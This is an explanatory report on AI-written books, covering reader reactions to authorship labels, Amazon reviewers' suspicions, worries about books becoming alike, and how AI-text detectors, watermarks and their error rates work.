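Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found a similar split with short stories. Readers found the AI stories more engaging but placed more value on the ones they thought a person had written, according to CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026).

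Not every study finds a clear label penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 Americans a 200-word story by Claude and credited it to a human writer, to Claude or to nobody. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 for the human name, 4.52 for Claude and 4.37 with no name, differences small enough to be chance. However, the gap between the two names is about 4%, close to the 6.2% Raj and colleagues found, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence against a penalty.

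The label did change how much work people imagined behind the story. They guessed the human writer had spent about 148 minutes on it and Claude about 6. Those who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, even among readers who knew that AI had written it, although people who enjoy a story may assume it took longer to write. Of the 300 people recruited, 43 could not correctly recall the author credit they had just seen, which matters for any labelling scheme.

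AI books may also lose fewer sales than readers' complaints about AI authorship suggest. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Half of 654 readers believed Brown had written it, and half knew ChatGPT had. The researchers stopped the story in the middle and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to reach the end, and how many minutes of typing work they would do for it. A randomly drawn price then decided whether they got to read on, so nobody could gain by understating what the ending was worth to them.

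Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest drop, and judged it less authentic in particular. Yet they offered almost the same amount of money as the other readers, within 0.2 cents, and about as much work. Of all the readers, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Even in this group, those who knew about the AI offered about as much as the others.

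The stakes were small. Everyone had also already begun the story, so the experiment could not measure the reluctance of someone who would never pick up a novel labelled as AI-generated. Still, the result suggests that surveys in which readers say they prefer human authors will overstate what they would pay for human-written work.

### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

Readers on Amazon see no label for AI-generated books, so some guess whether a book is one. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories in February and March 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review accused the book of being AI-written, and its scores were largely consistent with a second model's and with a human check.

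Only 38 of the 863 reviews (4.4%) made a fairly clear accusation. In the Generative AI category, which holds books about the technology, 13 of 37 reviews (35.1%) did. All 13 were about the same three titles. In the other seven categories combined, the rate was about 3%. The sample favours the critical reviews that other customers had voted most helpful, so it reflects the criticism a shopper is most likely to see rather than the opinion of readers generally.

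Many accusations were really complaints about quality. Of the 36 that Dibia could sort by evidence, seven had none and another seven were based mainly on shallow content. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being "AI-generated", by which they meant generic.

The subject of a book also affected how readers explained their disappointment. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallowness, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about gardening, history or self-help. Books about AI may well contain more AI-generated text, which would justify some of the difference.

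Some reviewers of gardening books had better grounds. They reported photographs of the wrong plants and authors who did not seem to exist. When several readers independently cite concrete evidence like this, their case is much stronger than one reader's impression of the prose, but even agreement among reviewers doesn't prove who wrote a book.

The accusations didn't visibly hurt sales. Books with at least one had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their category, against 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Dibia studied only bestsellers, so any book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller lists would be missing from the data. An unknown author with only a handful of reviews is more vulnerable to such an accusation and has no way to disprove it in Amazon's reviews.

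### Will books become more alike?

Many writers ask the same few models for help, so critics fear that books will become more alike. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found a similar loss of variety in AI-generated ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. The AI's ideas appealed to buyers more on average and were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top 10%, but they were less novel individually and less varied as a group.

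AI can improve each writer's book while making books as a whole less varied. If a thousand crime novelists each ask a model for a twist, each may write a better book than before, but readers get a thousand books with similar twists. Terwiesch and colleagues studied student gadgets rather than plots, but they also reanalysed earlier studies of AI and creativity and found less varied ideas in all of them.

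They also found that newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Combining ideas from several companies' models, giving a model different personas or constraints, and asking for far more ideas brought the variety almost to the human level. A careful writer can do all of this, but someone producing a novel a week has little reason to.

In their sales study, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much unusual wording a finished book shares with earlier ones. They counted a phrase of five or more words as rare if it appears in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a snapshot of the internet containing 4.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture." A book's coverage is the share of its text made up of such phrases, after excluding the book itself from the search. High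 coverage means that much of a book's distinctive wording already exists in a few other books.

The researchers compared three groups of 200 books. Average coverage was 41.6% in self-published bestsellers with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI, 37.2% in self-published bestsellers with no flagged text, and 19.1% in fiction that had won or been nominated for prizes such as the Booker and the Pulitzer.

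Commercial genre fiction by people already shares far more phrasing with other books than prize-level fiction does, and AI adds a smaller increase. The gap between AI and human bestsellers is 4.4 points, about a quarter of the 18.1-point gap between human bestsellers and prize-level fiction. Some of the larger gap probably reflects genre, since romances and thrillers have many more books similar to them.

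Among the AI-heavy bestsellers, books that shared more phrasing tended to earn more, with coverage rising by 7.6 points for every tenfold increase in revenue. The human-written bestsellers showed no clear trend. The difference between the two trends is only suggestive, because it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

Coverage doesn't measure copying, because two writers can arrive at the same phrase independently and the method can't trace a phrase to a particular source. A rare phrase is also not necessarily a good one. The measure only partly addresses the complaint about sameness, because it excludes clichés, which are common online, and doesn't test how closely AI books resemble each other.

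The blind test partly addresses the concern about clichés. In prompted passages, clichés accounted for about a sixth of the link between a passage's detector score and the trained writers' dislike of it, and that effect nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. Stale prose therefore comes partly from a model's default settings. Training on 30 admired novelists to fix it would give readers better sentences, but in voices that already exist.

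### Early careers, open submissions and prizes

Most novelists learn by publishing, and their early work pays little while they improve. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case that 13 authors brought over AI training, Judge Chhabria warned that the volume of AI books might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from finding enough readers to carry on writing, while established authors with loyal readers would lose little. Chakrabarty and colleagues dispute that established authors would lose little, because fine-tuning can imitate a distinctive voice.

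The evidence on beginners is indirect. The novelists in the Cambridge survey who had lost income were already published, and newcomers are still releasing books on Amazon, though many of these contain AI text. The defenders' best reply is that most beginners were already living on other work, because most American authors earned little from books even before AI text spread. Counts of new releases can't settle the question, because the loss would appear years later, as fewer third and fourth novels.

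Open submissions are another way for new writers to get published, and floods of AI text like the one at *Clarkesworld* give editors a reason to close them. An editor who shortens the reading window, or reads only work from agents and familiar names, saves time but gives unknown writers less of a chance. This is not inevitable, since *Asimov's* still welcomes unpublished writers. But small magazines bear the burden of staying open, and most of the benefit goes to the writers they discover.

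Prizes depend on trust, because a jury honours a person as well as a book. The blind test suggests that skilled reading alone won't protect that trust. Trained writers chose fine-tuned AI over their colleagues' work more often than not, and some were shaken to learn it. But juries read whole novels and can ask a publisher or author for drafts, and they would probably have disliked the passages from AI that was prompted but not fine-tuned as much as these writers did. The test shows that a jury could be fooled for a page or so, but not that a whole novel could fool one.

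Debut authors have more to fear from suspicion of AI use because readers can't compare their writing with earlier books. One Amazon reviewer accused a well-known gardening writer of using AI because the new book "doesn't read like her at all". A beginner can't be accused on those grounds, but has no familiar style to cite in defense either. Many writers now start by self-publishing, and Dibia found that self-published books drew noticeably more suspicion than books from established publishers. Some of that suspicion is probably correct, which makes things harder for honest newcomers.

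### What writers and readers could gain

AI can help people who struggle to write for reasons that have little to do with talent. A writer whose hands tire after a paragraph can dictate rough notes and have a model put them in order. A novelist working in a third language can have the grammar corrected without paying an editor for every draft. These benefits are hard to quantify, but they are a reason not to treat every use of AI as fraud.

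Writers in this position risk criticism whether or not they use AI. One reviewer in Dibia's sample guessed that a book was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". Polishing with a model removes the errors that prompt such remarks, but an author who admits to it may face the penalty that Raj and colleagues found for AI-assisted writing. That penalty may be smaller if the author explains how much the model did instead of only labelling the work "AI-assisted". In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a participant who learned that AI had edited only about 10% of a text felt that it had simply filled in gaps in what a person had written.

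Besides lower prices, readers may gain more variety, as Chakrabarty and colleagues concede. Cheap writing makes it worth producing a romance set among Baltic lighthouse keepers for 50 readers, a book no trade publisher would commission. The range of subjects on sale can widen even as the sentences grow more alike.

Defenders also point out that people have adapted to disruptive technologies before. Abel and Johnson compare AI text with factory goods. Handmade goods still sell for more than machine-made ones that work just as well, and the Arts and Crafts movement of the late nineteenth century was partly a reaction against machines. On this view, the book market could divide, with some readers buying on price and others paying extra for a human author. In the disclosure study, participants who learned that a text was entirely human-written sometimes thought better of its author, which the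 researchers compare to the premium on goods marketed as handmade.

The comparison is less reassuring about jobs than about culture, since Abel and Johnson expect that falling production costs could substantially reduce work for creative people. It also holds only if buyers can tell the two kinds of book apart, as they can when a handmade bowl carries the potter's mark. Dibia notes that Amazon did not show customers the AI declarations it collects from self-publishing authors. Readers willing to pay extra for a human author therefore had no reliable way to find one.

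## How does software decide that a text was written by AI?

An AI-text detector works from the wording alone, so it can succeed only where language models choose words differently from people. Many early detectors looked for that difference by calculating how predictable each word is to a language model, which requires no examples of AI text. Detectors such as Pangram are instead trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell them apart.

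### Measuring predictability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, usually from among the likeliest. Anyone with a language model can run the same calculation on a finished text to find the probability of each word. Text from a model should contain a larger share of likely words than text by a person, who may choose a word for its sound or as a private joke.

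Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each *p* is the probability of that token given all the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words.

Pangram explains perplexity with a sentence that begins "I'm going to take my dog for a …". Suppose the writer ends it with "walk", and a model gives the last four words, "dog for a walk", probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. If the writer ends with "haircut" instead, and the model gives that word a probability of 1/512, the product is 1/65,536 and the perplexity quadruples to 16.

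A simple detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. According to the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the original version of GPTZero, one of the first commercial detectors, also measured "burstiness", the variation in perplexity within a text. The theory was that people mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, while models' sentences vary less.

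Low perplexity doesn't prove that AI wrote a text, because plenty of human writing is predictable too, including most business letters. Famous texts have especially low perplexity because they appear many times in a model's training data, so the model gives nearly every word a high probability. Perplexity detectors have therefore flagged the Declaration of Independence and *Frankenstein* as AI-written. Replacing some common words with rarer synonyms raises a text's perplexity, which makes these detectors easy to fool.

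Outsiders can't see the probabilities that a closed model such as ChatGPT assigned when it wrote a text, so a detector has to use an openly available model as a stand-in. Emi and Spero suggest that this is why GPTZero did best on text from open models in their tests.

Later methods replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison suited to each text. DetectGPT has a second model make many slightly altered copies of a passage, then checks how much the changes lower the passage's probability. A language model's own wording tends to be near a peak in probability, so almost any change lowers it, whereas changes to a person's wording are about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. The method is slow, and Emi and Spero used 100 altered copies of each text when they tested it.

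Fast-DetectGPT gets rid of the copies. At each position the model has already calculated a probability for every word that could have come next, so the program can work out how probable a text made of typical choices would have been. It then measures how far the real text departs from that:

score = (log-probability of the text − expected log-probability) ÷ standard deviation

If the expected figure is −180, the standard deviation is 10 and the text's actual figure is −150, the score is 3. A high score suggests that a language model wrote the text.

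Binoculars deals with unusual subjects. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara who studies astronomy, the result is full of words that look improbable to anyone who hasn't seen the request, and its perplexity may be as high as a person's. Binoculars therefore runs two closely related models over the same text. It calculates the text's perplexity under one of them, then calculates how improbable the other model's predictions are, on average, under the first. This second figure, the cross-perplexity, rises when the subject itself is strange. The score is the ratio of the two logarithms:

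score = log(perplexity) ÷ log(cross-perplexity)

Suppose the cross-perplexity of the capybara story is 30. A chatbot's version with a perplexity of 20 scores 0.88, while a person's version with a perplexity of 40 scores 1.08. The program flags texts with low scores because their words are no more surprising than the subject requires.

These refinements haven't made the approach dependable. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the human abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. Rewrites are probably hard to detect because the technical terms and the order of ideas come from the original, but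 much of the AI-assisted writing that reaches editors is of this kind.

### Learning from examples

A trained classifier learns from texts already known to be written by humans or by AI. It finds whatever differences separate the two groups, without needing a theory of how models write. In *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built a classifier simple enough for people to examine how it works.

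Researchers cut twelve detective novels, six by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers, into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words. They then told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rewrite every excerpt, keeping the key details but making the passage "structurally different to the original". In one rewrite, Sayers's "terrible crockery-smasher" became someone who "had a habit of breaking dishes".

The classifiers used only how often each word or punctuation mark occurred in an excerpt, not their order. The training excerpts contained 30,302 different words and punctuation marks. The most transparent of the five classifiers, a linear model, gives each one a weight, positive if it suggests AI and negative if it suggests a person, and adds up the weights of everything in the excerpt. If "indeed" had a weight of 0.8 and "quite" a weight of −0.9, two uses of "indeed" and one of "quite" would add 0.7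 to the total, which determines the label. Training adjusts the weights so that the totals give the correct label as often as possible.

Suvanto and colleagues trained five classifiers on 70% of the excerpts and kept 15%, about 2,400 human and AI passages, for a final test. The classifiers labelled between 93% and 98% of these passages correctly, and the linear model was the most accurate.

People did no better than chance at identifying the model's writing. The researchers showed 119 readers five pairs of excerpts, with 90 seconds for each pair, and asked which of the two came from the model. Of the 595 answers, 297 were right, or 49.9%. Few of the readers were native English speakers, and the excerpts were only four to seven lines long, so the test doesn't show how well an experienced editor would do with a chapter. It does show that the classifier relies on differences that hardly anyone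 could notice while reading. A slight excess of one word and a slight shortage of another, repeated across thousands of words, add up to a clear signal.

The researchers also checked that the classifiers weren't relying on incidental formatting, such as longer dashes in the AI text. Removing all punctuation and capital letters made no discernible difference to accuracy, so the classifiers must have been using word choice.

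Because the linear model's weights can be inspected, the researchers could see which words mattered. The most important pattern was that GPT-4.1 used a wider variety of synonyms than the novelists. The other patterns were changes in the language since the novels were written, Americanisms, the use of foreign phrases, and colloquialisms.

Most of this would not apply to a manuscript that a publisher receives today. Christie and Sayers wrote these books mostly in the 1920s, and GPT-4.1 modernised and Americanised their English. A classifier that treats modern wording as a sign of AI would work on these excerpts but misjudge a living novelist, who also writes modern English. Even the synonyms may come partly from the experiment, because a model that has to restructure a passage without losing its details will use different words, whereas a chatbot writing a thriller from scratch has no original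 to avoid. The test excerpts also came from the same twelve novels as the training excerpts, so the 98% result is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on another novel.

Suvanto and colleagues argue that their classifier would be hard to fool because it relies on many small features at once. That is a fair argument when someone swaps a few words to disguise AI-generated text. But a classifier trained on examples from another century could still mistake an honest writer's work for AI text.

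Other researchers have looked for features that depend less on vocabulary. *StoryScope* (2026) collected 10,272 writing prompts, each with a story by a person, and had five language models write stories from the same prompts, for a total of 61,608 stories. It describes each story by 304 narrative features, such as how it handles its theme, and trains classifiers on them. According to 404 Media, narrators spelled out the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones, and dialogue turned to philosophical debate in 59% of the AI stories and 34% of the human ones. The AI stories also had fewer subplots and played less with time. Features like these should remain when someone paraphrases a text to avoid detection. They are still averages, though, and narrators also explained the theme in about half of the human stories.

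### How Pangram learned from its mistakes

Pangram is also a trained classifier, but it uses a neural network similar in design to a language model instead of a list of word weights. The company has publicly released a smaller version, which *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes as an adaptation of Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta. Such a network can take account of word order and context, which a word count ignores. But nobody can read off its reasons as Suvanto and colleagues did with word weights.

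Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram, described the original training method in their 2024 report. They began with about 28 million human documents, including 15 million reviews, 7 million examples from books and 300,000 pieces of creative writing. They used only documents from 2021 or earlier so that hardly any could contain AI text.

To produce the AI-written texts, they gave language models "mirror prompts", each based on a human document. If the original was a three-star review of a restaurant, they asked for a three-star review of the same restaurant at the same length. For an essay, they first had a model suggest a title, then asked for an essay with that title. Sometimes they supplied the opening sentences of the original, which pushes the model towards the human writer's style and makes the two texts harder to tell apart. They also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".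 Without this matching, a classifier might learn to tell human and AI texts apart by topic, and would then fail when the topics changed.

The network's performance levelled off surprisingly early, at around 40,000 training examples for each kind of text, and even a million in total did not bring accuracy above 98%. Most of the examples were too easy to teach the network anything new.

Emi and Spero got past this by training the network on its own errors, a technique known as hard negative mining. They trained a first version on about 360,000 examples and ran it over the whole pool of human documents. People had written all of these, so any document it flagged was a mistake. They sampled up to 10,000 mistakes from each kind of text, had language models write a mirror of each one, added both the human texts and the mirrors to the training set, and trained again. They repeated this until the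 network stopped improving.

The AI-written mirrors matter as much as the wrongly flagged texts. Suppose the first version wrongly flags a stiff, formulaic cover letter. If the second round added only that letter, labelled "human", the network might learn that stiff cover letters are always human. Adding an AI version of the same letter forces the network to learn some difference between the two. On human documents kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, by the company's own measurement.

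Pangram's method avoids several of the weaknesses in the detective-fiction study. It covers many kinds of writing by a very large number of people, and its mirrors match the subject and length of the human text without rewording it. It still has a milder form of the period problem, because the human examples all predate 2022 and the AI examples are all newer. Living writers' English continues to change, partly because they read so much AI text, and Pangram acknowledges that it will have to adjust its training data as the language changes.

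### What a trained detector recognises

AI companies train chatbots to give clear and helpful answers. Pangram says its detector succeeds because this training leaves habits of style that are hard to suppress. New versions usually have the same habits, so a detector trained on one release can often recognise the next.

The blind test in which readers compared AI imitations of admired authors with human ones is good evidence for this explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models that had only received instructions, but only 3% of those from models fine-tuned on an author's complete works. Both sets of passages were machine-written, but fine-tuning had replaced the chatbot's usual style with the author's, which removed nearly everything Pangram could recognise. Pangram therefore detects the usual style of chatbots, which is a good guide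 to AI text as long as most people use unmodified chatbots.

The usual style of AI text can also change abruptly from one model to the next. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on abstracts rewritten by a company's earlier models, then tested them on rewrites by its next model. For 18 of the 20 new models, the detector caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but it caught 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta.

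They traced these failures to vocabulary. For every pair of models, they compared how often each word appeared in the two sets of rewrites, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two sets have no word in common. The greater the divergence, the fewer of one model's rewrites were caught by a detector trained on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Pangram 3.3.2 also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, although it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

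A newer method may avoid this cycle of retraining. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes asking one of the most advanced general-purpose models how much of a document is AI-generated, and counting the document as AI if the answer is half or more. These models rarely mislabelled human writing as AI-generated, and those that score higher on general ability tests were also better detectors, with a correlation of 0.94. If that pattern holds, detection will improve as AI models do, without anyone collecting matched examples of each new release. But the models' prose may become harder to recognise over the same period.

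### Human, AI-generated or something between

Pangram used to label text as human, AI or mixed. The mixed label was too broad to be much use to an editor, since it covered both a paragraph whose grammar a model had corrected and one that a model had expanded with new detail.

Pangram distinguishes two ways a text can mix human and AI writing. In the first, a person writes the start of a review and ChatGPT adds the rest, so the text has a boundary between human and AI words. A detector can handle this by splitting the text into pieces. In the second, a model alters words throughout a person's draft, so no split can separate the two contributions. For these texts, the detector needs to estimate how much the model changed.

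Pangram 3.0, introduced in December 2025, gives a text one of four labels: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or fully AI-generated (Pangram, 2025). The labels are based on a method called EditLens, which scores a text from 0 for entirely human to 1 for entirely AI. Its developers trained it on human texts and AI-edited versions of them, and measured how far each edit had moved the wording from the original. The network then learned to estimate that distance from the edited version alone, because an editor who receives a manuscript doesn't have the author's first draft.

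Estimating how much AI assistance a text received is harder than deciding whether a human or AI wrote it. Most detectors rely on AI-written text having a consistent style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that a linear classifier using only features of style identified text written by most models with more than 90% accuracy, though accuracy fell to 79% for one model, GPT-OSS 120B. AI editing left no such consistent trace. A label of "lightly AI-assisted" therefore deserves less confidence than "AI-generated", even when the same program produces both.

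Two later versions of Pangram matter for books. Pangram found that its previous model sometimes labelled the closing parts of AI documents over 2,000 words as human, and version 3.3 greatly reduced this error in May 2026. Version 4 followed within months. The Decoder reports that version 4 can distinguish text polished by a model from text that mixes human and AI writing. Pangram says this version also caught AI text in 98.83% of cases across 13 "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to get it past detectors.

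Automated use of version 4 costs 5 cents per 100 words, or $40 for an 80,000-word novel. Version 4.1 came out in October 2026. According to its documentation, the detector can't properly assess AI translations, so a publisher of translated fiction can't use it to check whether a translator did the work.

### How a novel becomes a single percentage

Detectors analyze a novel in pieces. Pangram 3.1 accepted at most 75,000 characters at a time, or about 13,000 words, and split that text into windows. The program gives each window a label, a score between 0 and 1 for the level of AI involvement, and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. It can't accurately classify passages shorter than about 75 words, so a single human sentence in the middle of an AI passage will usually get the same label as the text around it.

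Someone then has to combine the windows. In their study of Amazon sales, Chakrabarty and colleagues removed the parts of each book that weren't the story, such as the contents page and the acknowledgements, and sent every chapter separately to Pangram 3.3. They pooled the windows from all the chapters and calculated

flagged share = 100 × (windows with any label except "Human Written" ÷ all windows)

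If software divides a 90,000-word novel into 300 windows and flags 60 of them, the flagged share is 20%, which the study classed as "light AI text". If it flags 76, the share is 25.3%, and the novel would fall into the "substantial AI text" group.

The score counts a window that a model lightly polished as much as one it wrote from scratch, so it doesn't measure the proportion of the book that a machine wrote. If a novelist writes every sentence of a book and then has a chatbot tidy it from beginning to end, every window could get the label "lightly AI-assisted" and the book would score 100%. If the novelist instead has the chatbot write every third chapter and leaves the others alone, the book would score about 33%, even though it contains more AI-generated text.

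Pangram's scores for the degree of AI involvement in each window could separate them, but the formula doesn't use those scores. If the polished windows scored 0.2 on average, averaging the scores over the whole book would give the first novel 20% instead of 100%. Neither calculation is wrong for studying a market, where the researchers needed a rule they could apply to thousands of books, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which calculation produced it.

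Counting every assisted window also makes the figure more prone to error. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT was released. Pangram almost never labelled them "AI", but the false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as AI.

The label on a window also depends on the text around it. Pangram classifies each piece of a document in the context of the whole, which helps it with short or ambiguous passages. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Las Vergnas (2026) reports a few trials with version 4.1 in which some sentences changed category only because the surrounding text had changed. These were selected examples, so they can't show how often this happens. But they do mean that an author who revises one chapter could change the label on an unrevised paragraph elsewhere, and that an editor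 shouldn't assume the detector has traced a highlighted sentence to a machine.

The percentage also does not measure how much thought or work a writer put in. Las Vergnas points out that a researcher who accepts a chatbot's argument whole and one who tests every step of it over a long exchange can end up with the same wording, and so the same score.

### Watermarks

AI-generated text would be easier to detect if language models marked their own output. The best-known method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary again before each token, putting, say, half the tokens on a "green" list, and makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice, because a suitable green word is usually available. Someone who has the key can count the green tokens and compare the total with chance. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of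 about 7. If 140 are green, that is 5.7 standard deviations above chance, and the odds of a person writing the text by accident are less than one in 100 million.

Finding a watermark is far stronger evidence than any estimate from style, and the method is coming into use. Anthropic's Claude now adds one to its text, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Publishers still can't rely on watermarks, because only someone with the key, or with access to a checking tool from the company that holds it, can look for the mark, and each AI company would have its own watermark. Emi and Spero point out that many open models, which anyone can download, have no watermark at all, and that a second model can remove the mark by paraphrasing the text, since the new wording no longer follows the green lists. A writer hiding AI use can do either in an afternoon, so the lack of a watermark doesn't show that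 a person wrote the manuscript.

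## How often are detectors wrong, and about whom?

Editors can't check most text for a watermark, so they depend on detectors that judge style. These detectors can miss AI-generated text or flag human writing, and a detector that rarely makes one error may often make the other. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. With its threshold in the middle of the scale, it missed fewer than 2% of AI-generated passages but flagged 95% of human-written ones.

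### Human writing that detectors flag

The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* describes a 2026 test that any writer could repeat. The Guild pasted ten of its own articles into five AI detectors. All ten had been published in 2022 or earlier, so a reliable detector should have scored each at or near 0% AI.

| Tool | Lowest score | Highest score | Articles scored 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10 |
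| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% | 8 |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% | 8 |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% | 0 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% | 0 |

ZeroGPT gave a score of 66% to an obituary of the writer Joan Didion. A test of ten articles is enough to show that ZeroGPT and Sidekicker.ai are unreliable, but too small to show that the other tools are reliable. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all human-written articles would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

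Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, half of them from novels and the rest from news stories, blogs, reviews and résumés. With a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of them as AI-generated, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%.

Other researchers have since run Pangram on text they could trust to be human, usually because it was older than ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, used 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Nakajima and Mizuno used scientific abstracts, and Visokay and colleagues used old web pages. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author who works at Pangram, used public benchmarks. The last column below gives the top of the 95% confidence interval,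 roughly the highest error rate that each result leaves plausible.

| Human text | Pangram version | Wrongly flagged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed passages (Jabarian and Imas) | 2025 | 0 of 1,992 | 0.19% |
| Passages by well-known writers (Epoch AI) | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0.74% |
| Scientific abstracts (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 0.11% |
| Web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 0.04% |
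| English benchmark texts (Desai and colleagues) | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 0.04% |

These results fit an error rate of around one text in 10,000. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in mathematical writing, quotes Pangram's figure of 0.004%, or one in 25,000, for version 4. None of the samples is large enough to confirm that rate.

These rates are for single texts, mostly short ones, and a detector has many more chances to make a mistake in a novel. If it splits a human-written novel of 90,000 words into 300 windows and wrongly flags one window in 10,000, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. A single flagged window would be only 0.3% of the book.

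Old published writing is weak test material because a detector's makers may have trained on it. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by the organiser of a small romance-book community, tests Pangram on 45 forgotten books that had no digital edition to get round this problem. The blogger scanned the books and ran all 2.9 million words through Pangram, which labelled three of the 8,029 segments AI-assisted and one AI-generated. All four labels came from tables that the text-recognition software, itself an AI, had invented, in one case on a blank page. Pangram had flagged real AI text, but an author whose publisher had scanned a typescript this way would have had a hard time explaining it.

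Tests on old text also can't show how often detectors wrongly flag people who write now, after several years of reading AI prose. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, but nobody knows how many of the authors had used AI, so the false positive rate is unknown.

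Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent abstracts in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. It had flagged no theology abstracts from the earlier period, so the subject's traditional prose can't fully explain the difference. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or their English may have become more like a chatbot's, but the finished abstracts aren't enough to tell which.

Some editors ask a general chatbot instead of using a specialist detector, and the results depend heavily on which chatbot they ask. Desai and colleagues gave the same instructions to 72 models. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 flagged none of the fully human-written texts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper open model, flagged about one in seven. GPT-4o, from 2024, was little better than chance at telling human from AI prose.

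### AI text that detectors pass

Detectors miss AI text more often than they flag human text, partly because their makers set thresholds to protect honest writers. Jabarian and Imas had four language models write a counterpart to each of their human passages, matching its content and length. These are the miss rates with each tool's threshold set at 0.5.

| Model that wrote the text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
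|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

GPTZero missed less AI-generated text than Pangram for three of the four models, but it wrongly flagged more human text. Originality.ai's poor results come largely from its threshold. It gave many AI-generated novel excerpts low scores, but it gave the human ones even lower scores. When Jabarian and Imas lowered its threshold for novels to 0.0032, it missed only 0.2% of Claude Opus 4's excerpts and wrongly flagged 0.25% of the human ones. However, they chose that threshold on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes any tool look more accurate than it is. A publisher who left the threshold at 0.5 would have seen none of the improvement.

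Plainly prompted text from newer models is no harder to detect. Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for blog posts, stories and scientific passages, using prompts of a few words, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. Of 297 passages, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. On Desai and colleagues' larger and more varied set, Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts.

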